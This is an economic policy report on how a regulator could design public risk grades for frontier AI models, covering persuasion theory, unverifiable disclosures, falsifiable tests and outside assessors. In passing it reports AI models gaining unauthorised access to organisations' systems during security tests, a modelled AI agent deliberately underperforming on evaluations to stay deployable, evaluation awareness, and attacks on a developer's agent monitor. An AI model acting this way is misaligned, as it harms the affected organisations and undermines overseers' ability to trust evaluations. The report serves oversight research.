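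Small uncertainties are less of a problem. If the developer's threshold is somewhere between 0.69 and 0.71, showing red above 0.42 works for every possible developer and gives 0.93. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) prove in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* that typical persuasion problems can withstand very slight ignorance of the receiver's preferences, though some are fragile.

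### Would it help to ask?

The regulator could ask the developer for its threshold and grade its model accordingly. If both developers told the truth, the regulator would use red above 0.35 for a threshold of 0.6 and red above 0.6 for a threshold of 0.8. The chance of an acceptable decision would then be 0.875.

But the more cautious developer would lie about its threshold. When the regulator signals red above 0.35, this developer holds back models with risks between 0.35 and 0.6 that it would rather release, and its average payoff is 0.17. If it claims a threshold of 0.8, the regulator signals red only above 0.6, which is the cutoff the developer prefers, and its payoff rises to 0.21.

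A cleverer questionnaire would not help either. Kolotilin, Mylovanov, Zapechelnyuk and Li (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, prove that, for a yes-or-no choice with payoffs linear in the state, a single public signal can do as well as any scheme that tailors information to what the receiver reports. The argument looks at the receiver's expected payoff as a function of its private cost of acting, which here is the developer's threshold:

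- For any fixed plan of action, the payoff is a straight line in the threshold. Each developer picks the best plan open to it, so the payoff curve is the highest of many straight lines and is therefore convex.
- The curve can't fall below the payoff under silence, because a developer can ignore the signal, or rise above the payoff under full disclosure.
- Every convex curve between those two limits is the payoff curve of some public signal.
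- The slope of the curve shows how often a developer with each threshold acts.

So a questionnaire can't get developers to restrict more than 45% of models on average, and the limit of 0.80 still holds.

A regulator facing many developers with different thresholds therefore loses nothing by using one public scale for all of them, provided that the developers don't affect each other's payoffs. Kolotilin and his co-authors apply the result to a government that wants to influence many readers through the press. If the distribution of readers' opinions is log-concave, the government does best by closing every outlet more critical than some limit, and it would gain nothing by assigning different outlets to different readers.

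With more than two options, asking can help. In an example from Candogan and Strack, a seller controls information about a product's quality, and a buyer with a low, medium or high taste for it can take zero, one or two units. The seller does best by offering a separate signal for each taste, which sells more than any public signal would. A buyer with a low taste then buys nothing when quality is either very low or very high. The seller gives up the sales at very high quality to make the low-taste signal less useful to buyers with a high taste, who might otherwise pretend to have a low one.

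Candogan and Strack prove that with *n* possible types of receiver, the best public signal may achieve only 1/*n* of what tailored signals can. Their worst case is rather contrived, since the types have identical preferences and the sender wants each to do something different. Still, when developers choose among full release, limited access and delay, a regulator might do better with several private grading scales than with a single public one, if it could stop developers from comparing grades.

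Private payoffs also slightly increase the number of values a signal needs. For a yes-or-no choice, *n* possible thresholds divide the posterior means into *n* + 1 ranges. The regulator can merge any two values in the same range, so with two thresholds the signal needs at most three values. Candogan and Strack show that with more options, the signal for each type needs at most *n* + 2 values within any interval of risk that it pools. The odd rule has the nested structure they describe, with red spanning risks from 0.4 to 1, amber entirely inside that span, and green outside it.

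### When the developer has run its own tests

In the two-state example, the prior chance of danger is 0.3. If the regulator publishes red for 3/7 of the safe models, a developer that sees red puts the odds of danger at 1 to 1, just enough for it to restrict the model. Now suppose the developer has also run its own test, and the reassuring result halves the odds of danger. After red, the odds are then 1 to 2, or a one in three chance of danger, so the developer releases the model.

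To persuade this developer, red has to leave odds of 2 to 1 before the private test halves them. If *f* is the share of safe models that get red, the condition is

(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (1 ÷ f) × ½ ≥ 1

so *f* can be at most 3/14, half the old rate. Red then covers 30 dangerous models and 15 safe ones in every hundred.

The developer's test must sometimes give a worrying result too. Say that the result is reassuring for 80% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. A reassuring result halves the odds of danger and a worrying one triples them. If the regulator does not know what the developer found, its choices have these effects:

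| What the regulator does | Models restricted out of 100 | Developer's correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 32 | 74 |
| Red for 3/7 of safe models | 24 | 82 |
| Red for 3/14 of safe models | 45 | 85 |

The old rule is now worse for this regulator than sending no signal. Developers with reassuring results ignore red, while developers with worrying results learn from green that their models are safe and release eight that they would otherwise have held back. Under the regulator's best rule, both groups follow the signal, but the regulator has to send fewer false alarms and gets 45 restrictions instead of 60.

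Here the developer's test both informs the developer directly and forces the regulator to be more informative. In some communication games, however, better outside information makes senders reveal so much less that the receiver ends up worse off, according to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*.

A weak private test does little damage if the regulator allows for it. A reassuring result that lowers the odds by only 10% reduces the highest workable share of false alarms from 3/7 to about 0.39, and the regulator can still get 57 models in a hundred restricted. According to Gradwohl and colleagues, earlier papers by Hu and Weng and by Matysková and Montes show more generally that the sender's best payoff approaches the standard one as the receiver's private information becomes uninformative. Frontier developers' private information is unlikely to be that weak, because they have usually tested a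 model for longer than any outsider, and regulators often rely on what developers tell them about it.

### When the two sides start from different beliefs

A developer may also be more optimistic than the regulator without having any evidence that the regulator lacks. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study a sender and receiver who know that they disagree about the state but agree on how likely each test result would be if they knew the state. They show that one side's posterior determines the other's, whatever the test was:

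developer's posterior for a state = regulator's posterior × w ÷ (sum of the same product over all states)

where *w* is the developer's prior for that state divided by the regulator's. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of danger at 0.3 and the developer puts it at 3/17, or about 0.18, which is half the odds. A red grade that leaves the regulator two-thirds sure of danger then leaves the developer at exactly one half. The highest workable share of false alarms is 3/14, as it was for the developer with a reassuring test.

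The two sides still disagree about how often red will appear, with the regulator expecting it for 45% of models and the developer for 35%. The regulator can therefore expect its warnings to raise the developer's estimate of danger on average, which would be impossible if both started from the same belief.

In the running example, an optimistic developer might think risks near 0 are most likely and risks near 1 are rare, with a density of 2 × (1 − r). If the regulator signals red for risks above 0.4, this developer's posterior mean after a red signal is 0.6, so it releases everything. The regulator's best line is then 0.55, and under the regulator's own prior the chance of an acceptable decision is 0.80 instead of 0.95. A pessimistic developer with a density of 2 × r restricts red models even if the line is at 0.35, so every decision can be acceptable. Publishing the exact risk gives a 0.65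 chance of an acceptable decision with any of these developers, because their priors no longer matter once they know the risk.

This kind of optimism is easier to overcome than optimism about how much harm a given level of risk would cause, because no signal about *r* can change the latter. But Alonso and Câmara assume that both sides put some probability on every state and interpret the test the same way. A developer that is certain its model is safe will stay certain, and one that thinks the regulator's hacking test measures the wrong thing can dismiss a red grade even if it shares the regulator's priors.

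Disagreement can also make persuasion worthwhile when it would otherwise be pointless. Alonso and Câmara imagine a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new policy. The policy's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. He therefore expects a benefit of 1.7, while she expects only 1.1. Although he is already more optimistic than she is, she can gain by running a trial that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5, and if it isn't, his effort rises to about 1.83. She expects the trial to raise his effort to 1.8 on average because she gives the second result a 90% chance, while he gives it only 60%.

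Alonso and Câmara prove that when there are three or more states and the receiver's action varies smoothly with its expectation, the sender can gain from some such test for almost every pair of priors. The result fits a developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards, but it doesn't carry over directly to a yes-or-no release. However, a regulator that designed its tests to exploit developers' mistaken beliefs would not deserve their trust for long. Even when the regulator and developer disagree, the signal never needs more values than there are actions or states, whichever is fewer.

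A regulator may not know the developer's prior. Kosterina studies a sender in this position, such as a drug company trying to persuade the US Food and Drug Administration, who assumes the worst prior within some set. If the regulator in the two-state example knows only that the developer puts the chance of danger at 0.2 or more, it can publish red for at most a quarter of safe models. At that maximum, 47.5% of models are restricted, whichever of those priors the developer holds.

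Past behaviour could narrow the range of possible priors. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), a sender knows the receiver's preferences but not its prior. The sender observes how similar decision-makers acted on information that the sender never saw, treats any prior that could explain their actions as possible, and plans for the worst one. Rosenthal finds a stable pairing of a best signal and a worst prior when there are two states and many actions. No such pairing exists with two actions and many states, as in the running example, so the regulator can't simply identify the worst prior and design its rule for that.

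### Outside tests that undo pooling

A regulator that gives the same red grade to models with risks of 0.5 and 0.9 relies on developers not knowing which risk their model has. Developers publish system cards, which report their own tests of a new model, and independent laboratories also test many models. A developer may already have learned from its own tests what the regulator's grade leaves out. If everyone learns the exact risk, developers release every model with a risk below 0.7, and the chance of an acceptable decision falls from 0.95 to 0.65, whatever the regulator publishes.

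A less informative outside test can do more damage than that. Suppose an independent laboratory publishes a list of the models that can complete a hacking task so hard that only models with risks above 0.9 can do it. Developers restrict the models on the list. But if a red model isn't on the list, its developer now knows that its risk is between 0.4 and 0.9, averaging 0.65, and releases it. The chance of an acceptable decision falls to 0.45. The list correctly identifies the most dangerous models, but it makes the regulator's warning about the other red models ineffective.

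A regulator that knows about the outside test can move its line:

| Outside test divides models at | Regulator keeps red above 0.4 | Regulator chooses the best line |
|---|---|---|
| No outside test | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Exact risk | 0.65 | 0.65 |

When the developer already has the list of models with risk above 0.9, the regulator's best line for red is 0.5, because red models not on the list then have an average risk of exactly 0.7, the developer's own threshold. The regulator has the least influence when an outside test divides models at that threshold. Such a test gives the developer all the information it needs to decide, so it has the same effect as knowing the exact risk.

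The grade itself might prompt someone to run the outside test. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, describe a sender who fears that the receiver will verify a signal, seek a second opinion or consult another expert, and so learn more than the sender chose to reveal. The sender judges each signal by the worst leak it could prompt. If everything could leak whatever the sender published, full disclosure would be one of its best choices. They assume that silence gives the receiver nothing to check and therefore causes no leak. An AI developer with its own safety team hardly needs a red grade to start testing, so that assumption may make silence look better for the regulator than it is.

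### Rules for an unknown outsider

If the regulator has no idea what outsiders might reveal, it could choose a rule that protects it against the worst case. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, propose a two-step method for the sender, here the regulator. The sender first keeps only the rules that give it the best guarantee against an opponent who sees the signal and then reveals whatever further information would hurt the sender most. From those rules, it then picks the one that works best if its own expectations about the receiver's information are right.

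Signalling red above 0.4 fails the first step because the red models' average risk is exactly 0.7, the developer's threshold. The opponent needs to identify only a few of the riskiest red models to bring the average of the rest below 0.7. Developers then release nearly everything, and the rule guarantees little more than the 0.35 that sending no signal would give. No rule can guarantee more than 0.65, because the opponent can always reveal the exact risk. Signalling red above 0.7 guarantees 0.65, because every red model's risk is above the developer's threshold and every green model's is below it, so no further information can change a decision.

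Dworczak and Pavan prove that, with a finite number of states, a robust rule must separate two states whenever some mixture of them would give the sender less than revealing them would. In the running example, the rule must separate risks below 0.7 from risks above it. They likewise find that a seller whose buyer may have private information about quality must separate goods worth more than the price from the rest.

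A robust rule can still withhold some information. In one example, half of defendants are innocent, a quarter have committed a misdemeanour and a quarter a felony. The judge convicts if at least two-thirds sure of guilt, and gives the longest sentence if a guilty defendant is at least 50% likely to have committed the felony. Under the standard solution, the prosecutor calls every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones "guilty", so 75% of defendants get the longest sentence. But if a witness occasionally exposed a felon, the judge would be slightly less than two-thirds sure about the others and would acquit them all. Under the robust solution, the prosecutor identifies every innocent defendant but does not say which crime the guilty ones committed, so 50% of defendants get the longest sentence if no witness appears. A hostile witness could shorten some sentences but could not free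 any guilty defendant.

Similarly, a regulator that uses red for scores above 0.7 doesn't need to publish exact scores. In the prosecutor's original two-state problem, though, full disclosure is the only robust rule, so a regulator that wants every model restricted would have to give up all its false alarms and accept restrictions on 30% of models instead of 60%. Dworczak and Pavan also allow for several receivers who coordinate on the outcome that is worst for the sender. For the two rival developers, who are each certain to restrict only once the mean reaches 0.8, the robust line would be 0.8 and the guarantee would be 0.55.

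Red above 0.7 protects against any outside information, but if none arrives it gives 0.30 less than red above 0.4. It also gains nothing if outsiders reveal the exact risk, because both rules then give 0.65. It helps only against partial leaks, and a regulator that can guess what those will look like can protect against them with a smaller loss. For example, red above 0.5 gives 0.85 whether or not a laboratory publishes its list of models above 0.9. Red above 0.4 gives 0.95 without the list and 0.45 with it, so red above 0.5 is the better choice if the regulator thinks the chance of such a list is more than one in five.

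## When developers' disclosures cannot be checked

This report has so far assumed that the regulator measures the risk itself. A real regulator may lack the staff, computing power or legal right to do that, and would then have to base its signal on what developers report. Those reports can be false or incomplete, but even honest ones have little effect on the deployment decisions of the developer that wrote them.

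### Telling developers what they already know

A developer learns nothing new from a grade that the regulator bases on the developer's own truthful report. If the developer knows its model's exact risk, the chance of an acceptable decision is therefore 0.65, the same as when outside tests revealed the risk.

The regulator's own tests help most when developers don't know how risky their models are. Suppose developers know the exact risk of half of their models and have only the prior for the other half. If the regulator relies on developers' reports, the chance of an acceptable decision is 0.65 for the first half and 0.35 for the second, or 0.50 on average. If it tests every model and publishes a red signal for those with a risk above 0.4, the average rises to 0.80, and all of the gain comes from models whose risk the developers didn't know.

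Developers' disclosures are sometimes incomplete because the developers themselves have missed something. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed earlier. In July the company had also disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the missed transcripts only in August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A later search of roughly 481 million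 transcripts found no other incidents as severe. The July disclosure was therefore incomplete although nobody had lied, and preparing for an outside review was enough to reveal the omission.

Even when the developer knows the risk, a truthful grade can inform customers, investors and rivals, whose reaction may change the developer's decision. Suppose the regulator publishes red for reported risks above 0.35, and a developer that releases a red model loses *k* in business. For any *k* up to 0.35, the developer then releases red models only if their risk is below 0.7 − *k*, and the chance of an acceptable decision is 0.65 + *k*.

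When only the regulator knew the risk, a loss of 0.025 was enough to make every decision acceptable, because it had to outweigh only the developer's expected gain from releasing an average red model. When the developer also knows the risk, the loss has to be 0.35, which is fourteen times as much and half of what release is worth before any harm. It has to be this large to stop a developer that knows its model's risk is just above 0.35, since that developer has the most to gain from releasing a red model.

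### The price of an honest report

A loss that large also gives developers a strong reason to lie. If nobody can check the report, the developer of a model with a risk of 0.5 reports 0.1, gets a green signal, and keeps its customers. The chance of an acceptable decision returns to 0.65. A green signal becomes less informative, because every model with a risk below 0.7 now gets one, and the average risk of a green model doubles from 0.175 to 0.35. Rivals who distrust a competitor's warnings have as much reason to distrust its claims that a model is safe.

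Let *p* be the chance that someone detects a false report and *F* the penalty. For a developer that would release the model either way, a lie saves *k* and costs *p* × *F* on average, so it reports truthfully only if

p × F ≥ k

If *k* is 0.35 and the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty has to be 3.5, which is five times the value of release before any harm. Raising the fine above 0.7 has no effect on a company that can't lose more than that, so for such a company the chance of detection has to be at least one half.

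A weaker deterrent does some good, even though developers still lie. A developer that lies and releases pays *p* × *F* on average, so it stops releasing models that are only just worth releasing. The chance of an acceptable decision becomes 0.65 plus the smaller of *k* and *p* × *F*. If *k* is 0.35 and the expected penalty is 0.1, the chance is 0.75. The public still can't rely on a green signal, and customers who realise this may stop rewarding it.

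Actual fines look small by this standard. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If one violation in ten is detected, the expected fine is at most $100,000, which deters only violations that save the developer less than that. Avoiding a delay to a frontier launch could easily save more.

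### How much an unchecked report can convey

An unchecked report can still convey something if the developer's interests are close enough to the regulator's. Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk makes this condition exact. Suppose the regulator chooses how strict its oversight is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the strictness to equal the risk. The developer knows the risk and wants the strictness to be a fixed amount *b* below it. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

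If *b* is 0.15, the regulator can't trust an exact number, because the developer would always understate the risk. But it can believe a report of "low" or "high" if "low" covers risks up to 0.8. It then chooses a strictness of 0.4 after "low" and 0.9 after "high", the average risk in each case. A developer whose model has a risk of exactly 0.8 would like a strictness of 0.65, which is equally far from 0.4 and 0.9, so it has no preference between the two reports. Developers of safer models prefer "low" and those of riskier models prefer "high", so they all report truthfully.

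With risk equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an equilibrium with *N* distinct reports exists only if

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

At *b* = 0.05 the developer can make three distinct reports. Once *b* reaches 0.25 it can make only one, which conveys nothing. The developer's reports are coarse because nobody would believe finer ones, whereas the regulator chooses coarse red and green signals because pooling gets more models restricted.

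The running example is an extreme case in which unchecked reports cannot reveal risk. A developer that wants to release its model prefers green at every level of risk, so developers whose models carry different risks have no reason to send different reports.

### When silence counts as bad news

When customers can check disclosures, competition for their money can lead all but the riskiest developers to disclose. Suppose models' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, developers can either prove their model's exact risk for free or stay silent, and customers reduce what they pay for a model by the risk they expect. If every developer stayed silent, customers would expect a risk of 0.5, so every developer with a safer model would disclose. The remaining silent developers' models would have an average risk of 0.75, so those with risks between 0.5 and 0.75 would disclose too. The average would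 then rise to 0.875, and the process would continue until only the riskiest possible model was left and customers took silence to mean the highest possible risk. Economists call this process unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom set out its logic in 1981.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *When Life Gives You AI* and note that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. One reason is that disclosure has a cost. If proving the risk costs 0.1, a developer gains from it only when silence would make its model look more than 0.1 riskier than it is. The developers that stay silent are then those with the riskiest 20% of models, whose average risk is 0.9. For AI developers, disclosure may also give useful details to rivals or attackers, and that harm could be much greater than the expense of writing the report.

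Readers may also not know whether the developer has any evidence to disclose. Suppose one developer in five has none, regardless of how risky its model is, and can't prove that it has none. A developer with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for one without evidence. Silence and disclosure are equally good for a developer whose model has a risk of about 0.69. Developers with riskier models stay silent, so nearly a third of those with evidence withhold it. If customers naively treat a silent developer's model as average, every developer with a risk above 0.5 can stay silent indefinitely.

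Unravelling also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as bad news. A high score on a hacking test alarms a regulator but may attract customers who sell security services, so a missing score is hard to interpret. Real models also have hundreds of scores, so a developer can publish the flattering ones and delay the others or put them in a long document that few people read in full.

A partial disclosure can still be useful to readers if it is accurate. Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment in which people could delegate tasks to AI systems from a pool of good and bad ones. People who saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data avoided bad systems at high rates. People who saw both measures also avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right nine times in ten, and did about 20% worse than if they had delegated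 everything. This gives some support to simple grades. But the experimenters chose what to reveal, and a developer choosing its own measure might not pick accuracy.

### Tests that the developer can falsify

A developer that cannot lie about a test result may still be able to tamper with what goes into the test. It could train a model on questions like the regulator's, or submit a version that customers will never use. Either would lower the model's measured risk without lowering its true risk. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask what test works best when the tested party can tamper with the inputs at a cost.

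Suppose the regulator wants only models with a true risk of 0.35 or less to get a green signal. A green signal adds 0.25 to the developer's payoff, and each 0.1 by which the developer lowers the measured risk reduces that payoff by 0.05. The developer will therefore lower the measured risk by up to 0.5 to get a green signal.

| When the regulator publishes green | Share of all models that wrongly get green |
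|---|---|
| Measured risk of 0.35 or less | 50% |
| Measured risk of 0 | 15% |
| Always at 0, and with probability 1 − 2 × measured risk up to 0.5 | About 2% |

The first rule fails because developers falsify the results of every model with a true risk between 0.35 and 0.85. The second requires a score that no developer could honestly report, but that developers of fairly safe models can reach by falsifying their results. This wastes some money, but it separates them from the developers of the riskiest models, for whom reaching that score costs too much.

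The third rule gives developers of riskier models a reason to be honest. A model with a true risk of 0.4 has a 20% chance of green if its developer does not falsify the result. Falsifying it down to 0 would reduce the developer's payoff by 0.2 but raise the chance of green by 80 percentage points, which is also worth 0.2, so the developer gains nothing. Developers of safe models face a similar tie, and the rule is based on the assumption that they falsify.

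Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best tests in their model set a stricter standard than the one the regulator cares about and give some undeserving AI models a chance of approval. They also find that the regulator can do better if it can sometimes detect falsification, but only if the test has more possible results than pass and fail. The theory is elegant but would be awkward as policy, because the regulator would have to know what falsification costs and explain why it expects developers of safe models to cheat while some unsafe models receive a green signal at random.

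### When the use of a score changes the score

The AI model itself may also affect the result. Proposition 12 of *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, which assumes that an AI agent cares about being deployed, concerns an evaluation that measures performance perfectly. The agent has a capability η and chooses a performance *a* no higher than that. Underperforming costs it ½(η − a)². With probability ω the public sees the score, and a higher score makes later deployment less likely. The agent's best performance is

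a = η − δ × B × ω × ν, or 0 if that is negative

where *B* is the value of deployment to the agent, δ is the weight it puts on the future, and ν is how much each point of a published score lowers the chance of deployment. Take δ × B × ν = 0.2 and a capability of 0.8. The agent scores 0.8 if the public never sees the result, 0.7 if the public sees it half the time, and 0.6 if the public always sees it. The test is equally accurate in all three cases, so publishing more of its results gives the public a lower score to look at.

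A regulator that knew all of these quantities could add 0.2 back to every published score above zero, because the shortfall doesn't depend on the agent's capability. It couldn't correct the scores of agents with capabilities of 0.2 or less, because they all score 0. The larger problem is that nobody knows how much a real model values deployment, if at all. The effect also depends on what follows from a high score. When two agents in the same paper's model compete for one deployment and the better performer is favoured, both try harder than they otherwise would.

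The proposition is about a stylised agent and isn't evidence that current models behave this way. But in a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the related concern that a model's awareness of being tested weakens the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the same issue among the limitations of its analysis.

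### What developers disclose in practice

Much of the evidence on voluntary disclosure comes from smaller companies. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that a coalition of US state and local governments asks vendors to complete. They read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from governments and vendors. Officials wanted to use the forms to assess risk and vet purchases, but vendors often treated them as marketing or as a harmless formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that officials needed.

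Vendors had little to gain from giving detailed answers, and they worried about legal risk, competitors and how readers would interpret what they wrote. The coalition's review mostly checks whether a form is complete, not whether it is accurate. These vendors chose to take part, and they sell things like document assistants and survey tools, so frontier developers may behave differently. Still, a fixed list of questions didn't produce anything like unravelling, because a vague answer counts as a response and so doesn't look like silence. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are more useful for starting a conversation with a vendor than as standalone assessments.

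Frontier developers' safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle catastrophic risks, are similarly vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not just the result of impossible criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

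Most companies' frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. This wording matters more here than the total scores, because an outsider can't show that a company has broken a promise to pause "as appropriate". Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks could encourage such language, since precise promises are the easiest to break. The scores involve some subjective judgement and measure what companies wrote down, so a company could act more or less carefully than its framework suggests.

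METR's reviews of Anthropic provide rare evidence of what a developer leaves out of its public disclosures. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low (misaligned models have aims their developer didn't intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

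The withheld examples were bad news, as the unravelling argument predicts. But readers of the public version couldn't safely have inferred that from the gaps, because a careful company would also withhold descriptions of weak monitoring that might help someone exploit it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi credits the company with candour, presuming that it hasn't left out the worst without saying so. Anthropic did volunteer some embarrassing facts, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Only people with access to the internal version can judge whether thezvi's presumption is right.

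Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic had also allowed critical reviews to be published before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Even so, a veto weakens the evidence from favourable reviews, because the public can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked.

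### What outside assessors can restore

Each remedy repairs a different assumption:

| Remedy | What it restores | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false reports | Honest reporting | The expected penalty has to match the cost of a red grade |
| Compulsory answers to fixed questions | Suspicion of silence | Vague answers still count as answers |
| Yearly outside audits | Outsiders' ability to check promises | Vague promises leave little to check |
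| Assessors inside the company | Outsiders' ability to check claims and omissions | The developer usually sees the findings too |
| The regulator's own tests | The regulator's chance of knowing more than the developer | They change few decisions if the developer already knows the risk |

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Charnock and colleagues themselves favour embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices.

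Early trials found things the developers had missed. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

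On 15 October Anthropic announced a longer arrangement with METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators were moving into Anthropic and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reason for using such evaluators: the company can't publish safety information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but evaluators can examine it and publish their conclusions.

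Better access has not led to more published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a review with far more access than the October one. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot check much of what METR reported.

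METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether it mattered. In the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all taken part in a pilot review, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a statement that, except where noted, no further redactions were important to the conclusions. Readers of such a statement learn whether an omission matters without learning what was omitted. This yes-or-no signal removes much of the doubt about whether a developer has withheld bad news by redacting it as a trade secret.

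Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure about an embedded assessment:

1. no information
2. a statement that the review took place
3. a summary report
4. a detailed report

They recommend the fourth at least once a quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

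Even the second level can matter. Suppose half of developers have had a review that can prove their exact risk, and the public doesn't know which half. By the same reasoning as before, a reviewed developer hides any risk above about 0.59. If someone publishes a list of the reviewed developers, silence from a company on the list becomes suspicious, so listed developers should end up publishing the results they would have hidden, provided that publishing them costs little. The developer also has to accept a level of disclosure before the review starts, because one that can choose afterwards will want a detailed report on a good result and no information about a bad one.

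Assessors also make penalties more effective. If they raise the chance of detecting a false report from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to keep a developer honest in the earlier example falls from 3.5 to 0.7, which even a company with limited assets might be able to pay. Unannounced visits, an option Charnock and colleagues consider, could help keep the chance of detection high. It would also help if assessors didn't depend on the developer for money. Anthropic accepts that assessors shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

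Most of these proposals concern how a company uses AI internally, so they don't yet provide a check on each release. They also weaken a coarse public grade because, under Charnock and colleagues' terms, the developer sees the full report before publication. AISI's private help to developers also weakens such a grade.

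## What published grades have done in other industries

Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of how AI developers respond to a regulator's public signals. Apart from laboratory experiments on commitment, the nearest evidence comes from industries where regulators have published grades for years. Most of those grades are meant for customers or investors, so the evidence is more about how the public reacts than about how to persuade a firm that does not know its own risk.

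| Published grade | Did firms know the rule in advance? | Did they change their conduct or only their scores? | Did coarse grades do better than detailed ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant hygiene, Los Angeles | Yes | Scores rose, but cleaner kitchens remain unproven | No comparison there, but a simple alert helped in San Francisco |
| Food warnings, Chile | Yes, a year ahead | Many changed their recipes | A warning shifted purchases where a detailed table had not |
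| Health insurance stars, US | Partly, since the rule changes every year | Both | Yes, in simulations |
| Bank stress tests, US | Partly, since the models were mostly secret | Lending changed | No direct comparison |

### Cleaner kitchens or kinder inspectors?

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for many years before requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and a month later the county voted to require grade cards. From January 1998 each restaurant got a card at its next inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Inspectors deducted a fixed number of points for each type of violation, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches.

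Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Where restaurants had to display a grade card, average scores rose by 4.4 points, after allowing for changes in the scoring criteria. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. The restaurants presumably already knew their own results, so this suggests that a public reaction can affect a firm that learns nothing new from its grade.

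By the end of 1998 about 70% of restaurants scored above 90, but inspectors might have become more generous once a lost point could mean a restaurant lost its A. Jin and Leslie answered this objection with hospital records. Admissions for foodborne illness fell 20% compared with the rest of California, which generous inspectors could not have caused.

The hospital finding did not hold up when researchers re-examined it with more data. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the data from five years to 26 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before the original study period. The main cause was contaminated eggs, apparently from one large ranch. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak ended. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring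 Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found the same apparent effect of grading there.

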